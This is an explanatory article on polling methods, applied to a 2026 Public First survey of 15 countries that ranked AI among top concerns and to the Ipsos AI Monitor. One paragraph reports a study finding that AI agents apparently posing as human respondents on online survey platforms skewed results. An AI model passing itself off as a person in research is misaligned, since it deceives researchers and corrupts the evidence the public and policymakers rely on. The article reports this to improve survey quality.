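# The 2026 survey of 15 countries that ranked AI among the public's top concerns

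## How a poll ranks public concerns

In June 2026 the London research firm Public First published a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Zhang and Johnson reported in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third of them ranked the development of artificial intelligence (AI) among their top concerns for the next five years, which put it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry.

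How far that result can be trusted depends on how the pollster chooses the questions, decides whom to invite, weights the replies and combines results across countries. Some of these decisions can change the order of the issues, but readers seldom see them in a headline.

### The question

A prompted, or closed-ended, question gives respondents a list of answers to choose from, while an open-ended question asks them to answer in their own words. The two formats can produce very different results. *Writing Survey Questions* (2021), a guide from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, gives the example of a question about which issue mattered most to voters in the 2008 presidential election. When interviewers offered the economy as one of five issues, 58% chose it, but 35% named it without a list. Only 8% of those who heard the list named an issue that wasn't on it, compared with 43%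 of those who had no list.

An issue that the pollster leaves off the list of options has almost no chance of ranking, while a listed issue collects votes from people who would not have thought of it. The wording of an option also affects how many people choose it. In a 2002 poll that Pew Research Center describes, 34% of Americans wanted the president to concentrate on "foreign policy" rather than domestic policy, but 52% did when the option read "the war on terrorism". "AI development" and "AI taking people's jobs" might well draw different shares from the same public. People who fill in a questionnaire themselves also tend to favour items near the top, so careful pollsters shuffle the list for each respondent.

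Open-ended questions come closer to measuring salience, meaning how readily an issue comes to mind as important. An issue can worry people without being salient, since someone who hardly ever thinks about AI may still be alarmed when a pollster brings it up. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested by experiment whether answers given without a list reflect people's important concerns, and found that on balance they do. However, more people skip open-ended questions, and someone has to sort thousands of free-form replies into categories. A prompted question is easier to run, but it measures which of the listed issues people choose when they can see them all. If a third of respondents pick AI from a list, that figure does not show how many people have AI on their minds.

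The number of issues each respondent may pick affects both the shares and the ranking. If each person picks one issue, the shares add up to 100%; if each picks three, they add up to 300%. On a list of 15 issues, random choices would give each issue 20% if people picked three and 33% if they picked five. A share of 33% is therefore well above chance when people pick three issues, but equal to chance when they pick five.

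The number of choices a poll allows can change the order of concerns. If four people out of ten put prices first, four put crime first and two put AI first, AI comes last when each person has one choice. If the other eight all put AI second, AI comes top when each person has two choices, because it appears in all ten answers, even though nobody has changed their mind. Allowing several choices instead of one favours issues that many people rate fairly high over issues that some people rate highest.

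The time horizon of a question can also affect how concerns rank. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) gave random groups of Americans different versions of an open-ended question about the most important problem. When asked about the country "today", 51% named the economy or unemployment and 1% named global warming or the environment. When asked about the country "in the future", 37% and 4% did. When asked about "the world in the future", 19% named the environment and 18% the economy. Much of what people fear from AI also lies ahead, so asking about the next five years probably ranks AI higher than asking about today would. The effect may be smaller than in the experiment, however, because five years is much nearer than an unspecified "future".

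### The sample

In a probability sample, nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. For example, recruiters for the American Trends Panel, which Pew uses for its US surveys, write to households chosen at random from the Postal Service's address file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. In each household, they invite the adult with the next birthday. Those who join answer surveys, mostly online. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, 89% of the panel members approached in March 2025 took part, but the response rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who turned down the original invitation or later dropped out. This is a weakness because even a probability sample depends a good deal on participants resembling the people who don't take part.

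An opt-in online panel is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for a small reward. The pollster draws a sample from the pool to match quotas, such as a set number of women over 55 in each region. This is quick, and cheap enough to make a survey of many countries affordable. But people without internet access have no chance of being sampled, and nobody knows what chance anyone else has. The excluded group is small in the United States, where 5% of adults do not use the internet at all, according to a figure cited by OPRE (2024), a federal research office. It is far larger in India and Nigeria, where an online sample mainly reflects the views of people who are already connected.

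In 2021 Pew gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 US adults, drawn from three probability panels and three opt-in suppliers. It titled its write-up *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. Dutwin (2025), of the research organisation NORC, says that opt-in estimates often come close to known national figures but become less stable for subgroups such as adults under 30. Pew and NORC both run probability panels and so have an interest in the comparison, but there is little dispute among survey researchers that opt-in samples are less accurate.

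A newer worry is that some respondents to online surveys may be AI agents rather than people. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran detection tests on seven platforms. On six of them, between 6% and 20% of respondents failed at least one of the five most reliable tests. On the seventh, Amazon's MTurk, 41% did. Among people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed. The samples were small, from 76 to 205 respondents per platform, and a human who pastes in text could also fail. Still, the suspect responses skewed the results, because they rated the use of AI to fill in surveys as markedly more ethical than the other responses did. Ordinary fraud can also skew results. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, reports that the pollster YouGov re-examined a 2024 survey on churchgoing in Britain and found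 enough fraudulent respondents to shift the main result by a few points.

### Weighting

No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters give some respondents more weight than others. The usual method, raking, adjusts the weights for one trait at a time and repeats the cycle until the weighted sample matches known population totals on every trait.

In an invented example, a sample of 100 people has 40 under the age of 45 and 60 older, and 40 men and 60 women, while the population splits evenly on both traits. The first step corrects for age by giving each younger respondent a weight of 50/40, or 1.25, and each older one a weight of 50/60, or about 0.83. The two age groups now count equally, but the men's weights add up to 37.5 and the women's to 62.5. The second step corrects for sex by multiplying the men's weights by 50/37.5 and the women's by 50/62.5.

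| | Men under 45 | Women under 45 | Men 45 and over | Women 45 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| After the age step | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25 | 25 |
| After the sex step | 16.7 | 30 | 33.3 | 20 |

After this first round, the sex totals are correct, but the second step has made the age totals slightly wrong again, with the under-45s adding up to 46.7 instead of 50. A second round brings them to 49.8, and after a few more rounds the changes are too small to matter.

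Raking can visibly change a result. Suppose 6 of the 10 younger men name AI as a top concern, along with 12 of the 30 younger women, 9 of the older men and 6 of the older women. The raw share is 33%. One round of raking raises it to 36%, because each younger man now counts as 1.67 people and each older woman as only 0.67.

Public First uses raking in its polls. It weights UK surveys by age and gender, region and social grade (Walkden, 2026, *New Polling for Google UK*). It weighted a 2024 US survey by age and gender, region, ethnicity and education (Murphy, 2024, *New Polling on attitudes towards AI in the UK and US*). In both countries the firm "interlocks" age and gender, setting separate targets for younger men, younger women and so on, instead of one target for age and another for sex as in the example above.

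Raking corrects a sample only on the traits it uses. If people who join online panels are more at ease with technology than others of their age, sex and region, the weighted sample will still be more at ease with technology than the public. That could matter in a survey about AI, though it hardly matters for most subjects.

### The margin of error

A random sample will miss the true figure by some amount, purely through the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample, pollsters usually express this as

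margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. If a pollster drew many random samples in the same way, about 95 in 100 would give a share within this distance of the truth; the 1.96 comes from that choice of 95%.

The survey covered 18,000 people in 15 countries, or about 1,200 per country. If the proportion p is one third, p(1 − p) is 0.222. Dividing by 1,200 and taking the square root gives 0.0136, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. For all 18,000 respondents together, the same calculation gives 0.7 points, so a sample 15 times as large reduces the margin only by a factor of about four.

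Rankings are less certain than single percentages because they depend on the gap between two figures, and both can be off. If about a third of a country sample of 1,200 picks each of two issues, and people pick them independently of each other, the margin of error on the gap is about 3.8 points, so an issue that leads another by two points in one country may not be ahead. Margins are wider for subgroups. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, puts the margin for 200 respondents at 6.9 points.

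Weighting also widens the margin of error. For the 3,605 Americans in Pew's March 2025 survey, the formula gives at most 1.6 percentage points, but Pew reports 1.9 after accounting for its weights.

The margin of error does not strictly apply to an opt-in panel, because the formula assumes a random sample and the panel is made up of volunteers. AAPOR restricts the term to surveys in which participants have a known, non-zero chance of inclusion. Some pollsters instead publish a "credibility interval" for opt-in samples, which has the same plus-or-minus form but rests on a statistical model whose assumptions may be hard to check. The larger danger with volunteers is bias, which does not shrink as the sample grows. If panel members are five points more worried about AI than the public, interviewing 18,000 of them instead of 1,200 gives a more precise estimate that is still about five points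 too high. The 0.7 and 2.7 points are best read as the minimum uncertainty in an opt-in survey.

### Totals across countries

In a hypothetical poll, 20% of people in India, 45% in the United States and 40% in Singapore name AI as a top concern.

| | Share naming AI | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| India | 20% | 1,000 million |
| United States | 45% | 270 million |
| Singapore | 40% | 5 million |

The country average, in which each country counts equally, is 35%. Weighting by each country's adult population gives about 25%, because nearly four in five of these adults live in India. The country average describes a typical country on the list, while the weighted figure describes the people who live in those countries. Removing Singapore lowers the country average to 32.5% but barely changes the weighted figure. A pollster who interviews the same number of people in each country and pools their answers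 without weighting gets the country average.

Pew Research Center reports the median across countries, which is the middle figure when the national figures are put in order. Here that would be 40%. Three defensible methods therefore give 25%, 35% or 40% from the same answers, and a rise from one survey to the next may be due only to a change in which countries were included.

Comparisons between countries often use a net score, the percentage giving a positive answer minus the percentage giving a negative one. If 45% of people in a country expect AI to make society better and 35% expect it to make society worse, the net score is +10. The "net share of negative views" that Zhang and Johnson mention reverses the subtraction. A net score is useful for ranking countries, but it doesn't show how many people have no firm view. A country where 15% are hopeful, 5% are fearful and 80% have no firm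 view also scores +10.

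## The Public First survey of 15 countries

Public First released the survey in mid-June 2026. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reported the results in Politico on 15 June, and other outlets covered them over the next week. Some accounts date the survey to August, when the press reported on it again.

Zhang and Johnson class eight of the 15 countries as advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) and seven as emerging economies (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam). Public First did not poll in China, as Chen (2026) notes in the South China Morning Post report *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*. Respondents ranked their concerns and said what they fear from AI, whether it will make things better or worse, whether China or the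 United States leads in it, and whose AI models they trust.

### Method and funding

Public First's report and data tables should explain how the firm arrived at its figures, but neither is easy to find. The journalists who covered the survey in June do not give the wording of the question about concerns, the list of concerns or how many each person could choose. They also omit the interview dates, the number of respondents in each country, how the firm weighted the answers and combined the countries, and who paid for the survey.

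The firm's other polls from 2026 show how it usually works. For Google, it ran two anonymous online surveys of UK adults in March and early April, one of 5,583 people and one of 2,019 (Walkden). For Tools for Humanity, the company behind the eye-scanning identity service World, it surveyed 2,004 UK adults online over six days in January (Bezalel, 2026, *New polling for Tools for Humanity*). It weighted all three surveys by raking.

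A February poll for Politico is a closer model because it covered several countries. According to Politico's *Poll: Trump era tilts US allies toward Beijing* (2026), Public First surveyed 10,289 adults online over four days, with at least 2,000 each in the United States, Canada, the UK, France and Germany. It weighted each country's results by traits including age, gender and geography, and put the margin of error at two percentage points per country.

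The 15-country survey therefore probably also ran online, with volunteers from panels. It averaged about 1,200 respondents per country, well below the 2,000 in the February poll. In countries such as India and Nigeria, people an online survey cannot reach may also have heard little about AI.

The survey's client is unnamed, which matters because whoever pays for a poll usually has a say in the questions. Public First's clients include Google, which builds AI, and Tools for Humanity, which was co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. An AI company might like a survey that shows people using and valuing its products, but this one found Americans turning against AI and majorities wanting a pause in its development. The results therefore give no obvious sign of a client's influence, though this is weak evidence because nobody outside the firm knows which questions it decided not to ask.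 Public First belongs to the British Polling Council, an industry body with rules on what its members must disclose about published polls.

Despite the similar name, Public First has no connection with Public First Action, a US political group that the AI company Anthropic backs.

### AI's rank among the concerns

Just over a third of the respondents, or a little more than 6,000 people, put AI among their top concerns. Zhang and Johnson report that immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry ranked lower, but they don't name any issue that ranked higher. Their article opens with inflation, war and climate change as things that worry the world, but they give no share or rank for them.

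The phrase "among their top concerns" suggests that people could choose more than one. AI's share of just over a third would guarantee it a place in the top two only if each person had a single choice. If each person chose three, the shares would add up to 300%, so at most eight issues could have more than a third each, and AI could have ranked anywhere from first to eighth. If each person chose five, it could have ranked as low as fourteenth on a long enough list. Zhang and Johnson's headline calls AI "a top global concern", which would fit almost any of these ranks.

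The reports also don't give AI's share in any single country. This makes the comparison with immigration hard to interpret, because immigration is a major political issue in some of the 15 countries and a minor one in others. Suppose that 50% of people choose immigration in five countries and 15% do in the other ten, while 34% choose AI everywhere. AI then leads overall, by 34% to about 27%, but trails immigration by 16 points in the first five countries. Pooling the results tends to rank issues that worry a fair number of people everywhere above those that worry a great many people in a few places. AI may well be an issue of the first kind, and its overall lead does not mean that voters in Germany or Britain rank it above immigration.

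The choice of countries probably affects the result too. If Public First pooled equal samples, the eight advanced economies supplied 53% of the answers but have only about a quarter of the 15 countries' population. People in those economies are generally more pessimistic about what AI will do to society. If they also rank it higher as a concern, the share among all inhabitants of the 15 countries is lower than a third. Any one country has a limited effect, since raising its share from 33% to 60% would add less than two points to the total.

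### Fears and expectations

According to Zhang and Johnson, the most common fears included losing jobs to AI, humans losing control of advanced AI systems, and misuse by bad actors. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control", so Public First probably asked at least one open-ended question about fears. If so, people did not express the fear of losing control only because a list suggested it. It is unclear how widespread this fear is, because "many" could mean a tenth of the respondents or half of them.

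Dahlkamp reports that Americans' top worries were misinformation, job loss and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Job loss appears in both accounts, but loss of control is not among the leading American worries. The difference could be real or could come from the question format. Listing misinformation and deepfakes as separate options will draw votes to them, while people answering in their own words might mention neither, or might refer to bad actors in general.

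Hardly anyone in the survey thinks AI is unimportant. *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*, the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's summary of the South China Morning Post's coverage, reports that 46% said AI had already transformed the world and another 45% expected it to do so. Public First's report, which Zhang and Johnson quote, says that "almost nobody treats them as a dishwasher".

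Public First asked whether AI would make society better or worse, and the answers differed widely between countries. The United States and Canada had the most negative net scores, followed by France, the UK and Germany. Nigeria had the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Opinion was divided even in the United States, where 31% expected AI to improve society and 40% expected it to do harm, a net score of −9.

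Singapore is an exception to the split between rich and poor countries. It is among the richest countries in the survey, but Dahlkamp groups it with India as a place where people widely and persistently expect AI to be good for society. The coverage gives no scores for Japan, Poland, Indonesia, Mexico or South Africa. Ipsos, a much larger polling company, finds a similar regional pattern in its survey of 32 countries.

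Public First also asked about pausing AI development, and the Chamber quotes the firm as finding "clear support from a majority in nearly every country." Since the survey covered 15 countries, these must include some where people expect AI to improve society. People can expect a technology to do good and still want more time to prepare for it. But some of the support may have come from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, if Public First asked people whether they agreed that AI development should pause. This tendency is stronger in some cultures than in others. Support could also change depending on how long the pause would last, who would enforce it and what it would cost.

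An earlier British survey, which Public First ran with the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, shows how much stating a trade-off affects responses. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024) reports that Britons split 43% to 39% between developing AI responsibly at the expense of speed and moving fast to stay at the frontier. By contrast, 76% favoured immediately labelling AI-generated content and 70% favoured holding AI companies legally accountable for bad outcomes, neither of which required any sacrifice from respondents. Yet 56% wanted policymakers to move cautiously before passing new laws. British opinion may have hardened since 2024, but even then a question about a pause that mentioned no trade-off would probably have found more support than the forced choice did.

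### The American trend

Since 2024, Public First has asked people in the United States whether AI will make things better or worse for society, for themselves and for the next generation. According to Murphy, the first round was an online survey of 1,007 US adults from 1 to 3 May 2024. The table shows the results Dahlkamp reports, along with the net scores for society and the share who chose neither answer, both calculated from those results.

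| United States | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will make society better | 39% | 40% | 31% |
| AI will make society worse | 34% | 36% | 40% |
| Neither, or no view | 27% | 24% | 29% |
| Net score, society | +5 | +4 | −9 |
| Net score, own life | +15 | not reported | +5 |
| Net score, next generation | +10 | not reported | −4 |
| Net score, society, ages 18 to 24 | not reported | +4 | −13 |

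Almost all of the change in Americans' views of AI's effect on society came between 2025 and 2026. The share expecting AI to make society better fell by nine points, while the share expecting it to make society worse rose by four and the share choosing neither rose by five. Public First may have interviewed different people each year, so the figures show the overall shift but not which individuals changed their minds.

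Americans remain more hopeful about themselves than about the country. The gap between the two net scores grew from 10 points in 2024 to 14 in 2026. Expectations for the next generation fell by 14 points over the two years, as much as those for society, and went from clearly positive to slightly negative.

To see whether luck in sampling could explain these changes, one needs the margin of error for a net score, which is wider than for a single percentage. Count each person who answers "better" as +1, each who answers "worse" as −1 and everyone else as 0. The net score is the average of these numbers, and for a simple random sample

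margin of error of a net score = 1.96 × √((a + b − (a − b)²)/n)

where a is the share answering "better", b is the share answering "worse" and n is the number of respondents. In 2024, a was 0.39, b was 0.34 and n was 1,007, which gives a margin of 5.3 points. For 2026, assuming that the US sample was about 1,200, the margin is 4.7 points. The margin on the change between two separate surveys is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, here about 7.1 points. The fall of 14 points is twice that, so sampling luck is a poor explanation for it. The one-point slip from 2024 to 2025, however, means nothing.

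The fall among young Americans is less certain, although Dahlkamp calls it the most pronounced. About 12% of US adults are aged 18 to 24, so a sample of 1,000 to 1,200 would include only 120 to 145 of them. With samples of that size in both years, the margin of error on a change in the net score is about 21 points, which is larger than the 17-point fall. Unless Public First interviewed many more young people than their share of the population, the American figures alone cannot show that young people's views changed more than everyone else's, or even that they changed at all. Dahlkamp says young respondents in Britain mirrored the American results, which gives the finding some support.

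The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* puts "net positivity" among 18-to-24-year-olds in the UK at 62% in 2023 and 46% in 2026. The 2026 figure is hard to reconcile with the results above, since a net score of +46 would make young Britons far more hopeful than Americans of the same age, who scored −13 on society. The Next Web does not state the question, so the British figure may come from a different one, or it may be the share who feel positive rather than a net score. It is safer to treat the 16-point drop as a sign of the direction of opinion among young Britons than to compare the level with other figures.

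A constant bias among panel members makes every year's score wrong by the same amount, so the change from year to year is still right. That no longer holds if the mix of people on the panel changes, if more of the answers come from fraudsters or AI agents than before, or if the pollster changes the question or its place in the questionnaire. Placement matters because earlier questions can affect later answers. For example, people may give gloomier answers after questions about misinformation and job losses than after questions about the uses of chatbots. Still, none of these problems seems likely to produce a swing of 13 points in a year without any real change of mood.

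### China or the United States

Most of the June coverage led instead with the finding that in 11 of the 15 countries, more people thought China was ahead in AI than thought the United States was. The exceptions were the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam. Wilkins gives both percentages for five countries in *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI*. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those percentages.

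| | China ahead | US ahead | Remainder | China's share among those who chose either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 49% | 36% | 15% | 58% |
| United Kingdom | 44% | 26% | 30% | 63% |
| Canada | 40% | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| France | 40% | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| United States | 24% | 51% | 25% | 32% |

More respondents named China than the alternative in the first four countries, but China didn't have a majority in any of them. In Canada and France, a third of respondents named neither country. In the United States, the remaining 25% answered "don't know", and most of the remainder elsewhere probably did too.

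Several reports nevertheless described the plurality as a majority. Dahlkamp wrote that just over half of Americans, and majorities in Japan, India and Vietnam, saw the United States as dominant, and that people in the 11 other countries "see China as the leader". That is accurate, but a reader can easily assume that "majorities" applies to both groups. Less than two hours later, RT en Español's *Encuesta revela al líder en inteligencia artificial* (2026), from the Spanish-language service of Russia's state broadcaster, cited Politico and said that "la mayoría" (the majority) of people in the other 11 countries, including Germany, the UK, Canada and France, put China first. On 16 June, Chen gave the more careful "at least 40 per cent" for Canada, Britain and France. Three days later, The Next Web reported "a clear majority" in all 11 countries.

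The Next Web's phrase is wrong for at least four of the 11 countries. It would be true if it covered only people who picked either the United States or China, as the last column of the table shows, but that leaves out up to a third of the public. A majority of Germans could have put China ahead, since only 23% put the United States ahead, but the reports don't give China's share there.

Wilkins overstates the American result in the same direction by describing nearly half of US respondents as "down on" their own country's abilities. That figure combines the 24% who put China ahead with the 25% who didn't know who leads, and the second group weren't really criticizing the US.

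Some headlines also present an opinion as a fact about technology. Chen's article begins by explaining that many people believe Chinese models are ahead, but its headline states that China's AI is outpacing its rivals. The summary by the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce has a similar title, but its text includes contrary evidence. In June, the best Chinese models placed eighth and ninth on Code Arena, which ranks models by how well they build websites, and Anthropic's models held the other eight places in the top ten.

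The February poll for Politico suggests that the June result was not a fluke of one questionnaire. In Canada, Germany, France and the UK, a plurality thought China was more likely than other countries to develop superintelligent AI first, while a majority of Americans thought US technology, including AI, was better than China's. But the same firm ran both polls and probably used similar panels, so the polls could share errors.

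Pew Research Center got very different results in the United States when it interviewed 3,488 adults from its probability panel from 22 to 28 June 2026. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 36% considered China more advanced in developing AI, 12% considered the United States more advanced, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. In Public First's results, published a week before Pew began its interviews, Americans favoured their own country by 51% to 24%.

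Part of the difference must come from the answer options. Pew's respondents could say that the two countries were equally advanced, while Public First's American figures add up to 100% without that option. But this cannot explain the whole difference. Even if everyone who chose "equally advanced" had picked the United States, along with enough of the unsure respondents to reduce their share from 33% to Public First's 25%, the United States would have 38% and China 36%, still far from Public First's 51% and 24%.

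No obvious difference between the samples seems to explain it either. Members of online panels probably use AI more than other people, but among chatbot users in Pew's survey, China still led by 36% to 16%. It also led among men, by 31% to 18%, and among Republicans and Republican-leaning people, by 30% to 17%. Reweighting these groups could not put the United States ahead.

The most likely remaining cause is the wording of the questions. Pew asked which country was more advanced in developing AI. Press reports differ on whether Public First asked about leadership, dominance, or capability and innovation, and a question about dominance might make people think of the size of American technology companies. The two pollsters asked Americans similar questions in the same season and got opposite answers. No other pollster has asked Public First's question about concerns in the same 15 countries,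 and the answers may be just as sensitive to how the firm asked it.

### Trust in AI models

People do not necessarily trust AI models from countries they think lead in AI. When Public First asked whose models people trust, Japan ranked first with a net score (trust minus distrust) of +22, the United States second with +16, and China tenth with −8. The Next Web adds that people trust models from their own country most, and that opinion on China's models was divided, with both strong trust and strong distrust.

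The survey included respondents from Japan and the United States but none from China. Because people favour their own country's models, this lowered China's score, though probably only modestly. If Public First had added a Chinese sample the same size as each other country's, and Chinese models had scored +60 in it, China's overall score would have risen from −8 to about −4, still far below the American score of +16.

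Japan's first place is odder, because few people outside Japan use a Japanese AI model. Respondents may have been rating the country, or its reputation for reliable products, more than any AI system they had tried. The same may be true, to a lesser degree, of other countries whose models are little known abroad.

According to The Next Web, over 75% of respondents consider it important that their data stay in their home country. However, these opinions seem to have little effect on which products people use. Outside the United States, 19% of respondents said they did not trust American models, but most of this group still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which are all American.

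## The Ipsos AI Monitor of 32 countries

The finding that people in Asia and Latin America are more optimistic about AI often appears alongside Public First's results, but it comes from the Ipsos AI Monitor. Ipsos published the fifth edition on 2 June 2026, about two weeks before Public First's results came out. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that people in those two regions are on average more likely to be excited about products and services that use AI, and to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks. People in Europe and North America are on average more likely to be nervous. Across all 32 countries, an average of 51% are excited and 50% are nervous, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026).

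### Statements and samples

Ipsos shows people short statements and asks how much they agree or disagree with each. Three of the statements begin "Products and services using artificial intelligence" and end with "make me excited", "make me nervous" or "have more benefits than drawbacks". The questionnaire for the first edition, *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), described AI as "computers and robots doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence".

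The phrase "products and services" leads people to think of things they might buy or use. Someone who likes a translation app but dreads what AI companies will build next could truthfully agree that AI products are exciting.

For the 2025 edition, Ipsos (2025) interviewed 23,216 people in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025, more than nine in ten of them online. The samples had about 2,000 people in Japan, 1,000 in each of ten other countries, including Britain, Brazil and the United States, and 500 in each of 18 more. The minimum age ranged from 16 to 21, and outside India nobody was older than 74. In India, interviewers met about 1,800 of the 2,200 respondents face to face, and the sample covered only part of the urban population. Ipsos weights each country's sample to match census figures, then gives every country equal weight in the average.

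Ipsos puts the uncertainty of a result at 3.5 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 and 5 points for a sample of 500. A year-to-year change therefore needs to exceed about 5 points in Britain, or 7 in Singapore, to be meaningful.

The company also warns that in 12 of the 30 countries (Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Indonesia, Ireland, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, Thailand and Türkiye), the people it interviewed were more urban, more educated or better off than the general population. It advises readers to treat the results from these countries as the views of the more "connected" part of the population. This matters for the regional finding because most of the optimistic countries are on that list.

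### Excited and nervous at once

Since "excited" and "nervous" are separate statements, one person can agree with both, so the two percentages don't have to add up to 100%. For example, someone might enjoy using a chatbot and still worry about what happens to the private details they type into it.

The published figures set a lower limit on how many people feel both. In Thailand in 2025, 79% agreed with one statement and 58% with the other. These shares add up to 137%, so at least 37% agreed with both. When the shares add up to less than 100%, the difference is the minimum share who agreed with neither.

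| 2025 | Excited | Nervous | Agreed with both, at least | Agreed with neither, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 79% | 58% | 37% | 0% |
| India | 65% | 65% | 30% | 0% |
| United States | 38% | 64% | 2% | 0% |
| Japan | 46% | 29% | 0% | 25% |

The same calculation for all 30 countries gives an average of at least 9% who felt both excited and nervous. The true figure is probably much higher, since this minimum assumes the smallest overlap between the two groups that the percentages allow. Ipsos, which has the individual answers, says that in many cases the same people feel both emotions.

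Many Thais have strong feelings of both excitement and nervousness about AI products, while at least a quarter of Japanese respondents wouldn't say they feel either. Subtracting "nervous" from "excited" hides this difference, because it gives similar net scores of +21 for Thailand and +17 for Japan.

Age differences also suggest that people can be both optimistic and nervous about AI. In the 2022 edition, Ipsos found that 57% of people under 35 saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, compared with 46% of people aged 50 to 74. But 40% of the younger group were nervous, compared with 38% of the older group.

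Other pollsters ask people to weigh the two feelings against each other. For *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The median was 42% for "equally", 34% for "more concerned" and 16% for "more excited". "More excited" was not the most common answer in any country.

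The two formats gave very different results in Brazil. About half of Brazilians in Pew's survey were more concerned than excited, but in Ipsos's survey of the same year 57% were excited and 46% nervous. Part of the gap may come from the samples, because Ipsos reaches the more connected Brazilians and Pew finds more concern among people who use the internet less often. That explanation works less well for Italy, where Ipsos considers its sample representative of adults under 75. About half of Italians told Pew they were more concerned than excited, yet 49% told Ipsos they were excited and 44% said they were nervous. The questions probably account for much of the difference. Ipsos would count an Italian who feels both but leans towards worry as excited and as nervous, while Pew would count that person only as concerned.

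### The regional pattern

The 2025 country figures show which attitudes differ between regions. The table averages these figures by region, with every country counting equally. Mexico is grouped with Latin America, and South Africa and Türkiye are not in any of the four groups.

| 2025 | Countries | Excited | Nervous | More benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 8 | 65% | 52% | 67% |
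| Latin America | 6 | 57% | 52% | 63% |
| Europe | 12 | 42% | 52% | 46% |
| United States and Canada | 2 | 35% | 64% | 41% |

People in Asia-Pacific and Latin America were much more likely than Europeans to be excited about AI and to see benefits in it, but they were just as nervous about it. Their greater optimism therefore reflected higher expected benefits rather than fewer worries.

Nervousness followed language more closely than geography. It averaged 64% in Australia, Britain, Canada, Ireland and the United States, which Ipsos calls the Anglosphere. In the other ten European countries it averaged 49%, slightly less than in Latin America. A claim that Europeans are more nervous than other people therefore depends heavily on including Britain and Ireland, at least in the 2025 figures.

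In 2025, excitement about AI was highest in Indonesia (80%), Thailand (79%) and Malaysia (77%), and lowest in Canada (31%), Belgium (32%) and Sweden (34%). Nervousness was highest in Australia (67%) and India (65%), and lowest in Japan (29%), followed by Poland and South Korea (both 40%).

Several countries differed from the rest of their region. Respondents in Japan were less excited than those in any other Asian country surveyed, and 48% saw more benefits than drawbacks, about the same share as in Germany. Australia lowered the Asia-Pacific average; without it, 69% in the region were excited. In Latin America, 43% of Argentines were excited, about the same share as in Hungary, and both Argentina and Chile had more nervous people than excited ones. Poland and Italy were the only European countries where more people were excited than nervous.

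The warning about connected samples weakens the regional comparison. In 2025, 13 countries were more excited than the average of 52%. Twelve of them had samples that were either more connected than the public or, in India, drawn only from towns and cities. The exception was South Korea, at 69%. Ipsos considers its samples representative of adults under 75 in only two Asian countries, Japan and South Korea, and one Latin American country, Argentina. Japan and Argentina were barely more excited than the average European country.

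People in the groups overrepresented in these samples tend to be more positive about AI. In the 2022 edition, 59% of highly educated people saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 45% of those with little education, although the two groups were almost equally nervous. In 2026, 70% of workers with high incomes said AI had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with 54% of those with low incomes. A sample with too many educated, well-off people would therefore exaggerate the perceived benefits of AI and leave nervousness roughly unchanged. Asia and Latin America differ from Europe in the same way in the table.

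But the samples probably do not create the whole difference. The gap between the most and least educated was 14 points, while the gap between Asia-Pacific and Europe on the same statement was about 20. If education has a similar effect in each country, even a sample made up entirely of highly educated people would not produce a gap that large. The three countries with representative samples also saw more benefits than the average European country, though by only two points in Japan. The direction of the regional finding is probably right, but its size is doubtful, particularly for Latin America. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, could inflate it further, since people were asked whether they agreed with each of the three statements.

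### The trend since 2022

Ipsos interviewed people for the first edition in November and December 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. It did not ask about excitement until 2023.

| Country average | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous | 39% | 52% | 50% | 53% | 50% |
| Excited | not asked | 54% | 53% | 52% | 51% |
| Number of countries | 28 | 31 | 32 | 30 | 32 |

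The only large change is the rise in nervousness between the first two editions. *AI is making the world more nervous*, by Ipsos, reports that the rise averaged 12 points across the 24 countries that took part both times, so the change in the list of countries did not cause it. Nervousness rose in all 24 (Ipsos, 2024). It went from 26% to 50% in Italy and from 32% to 52% in France, but only from 52% to 53% in South Africa.

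Ipsos links the jump to the arrival of ChatGPT. This is plausible, because the timing fits and few other events could have made people in so many countries more nervous about AI at once. But Ipsos did not run the survey in the 18 months between the two editions, so the figures cannot separate the effect of the chatbot itself from that of the press coverage and public warnings that followed.

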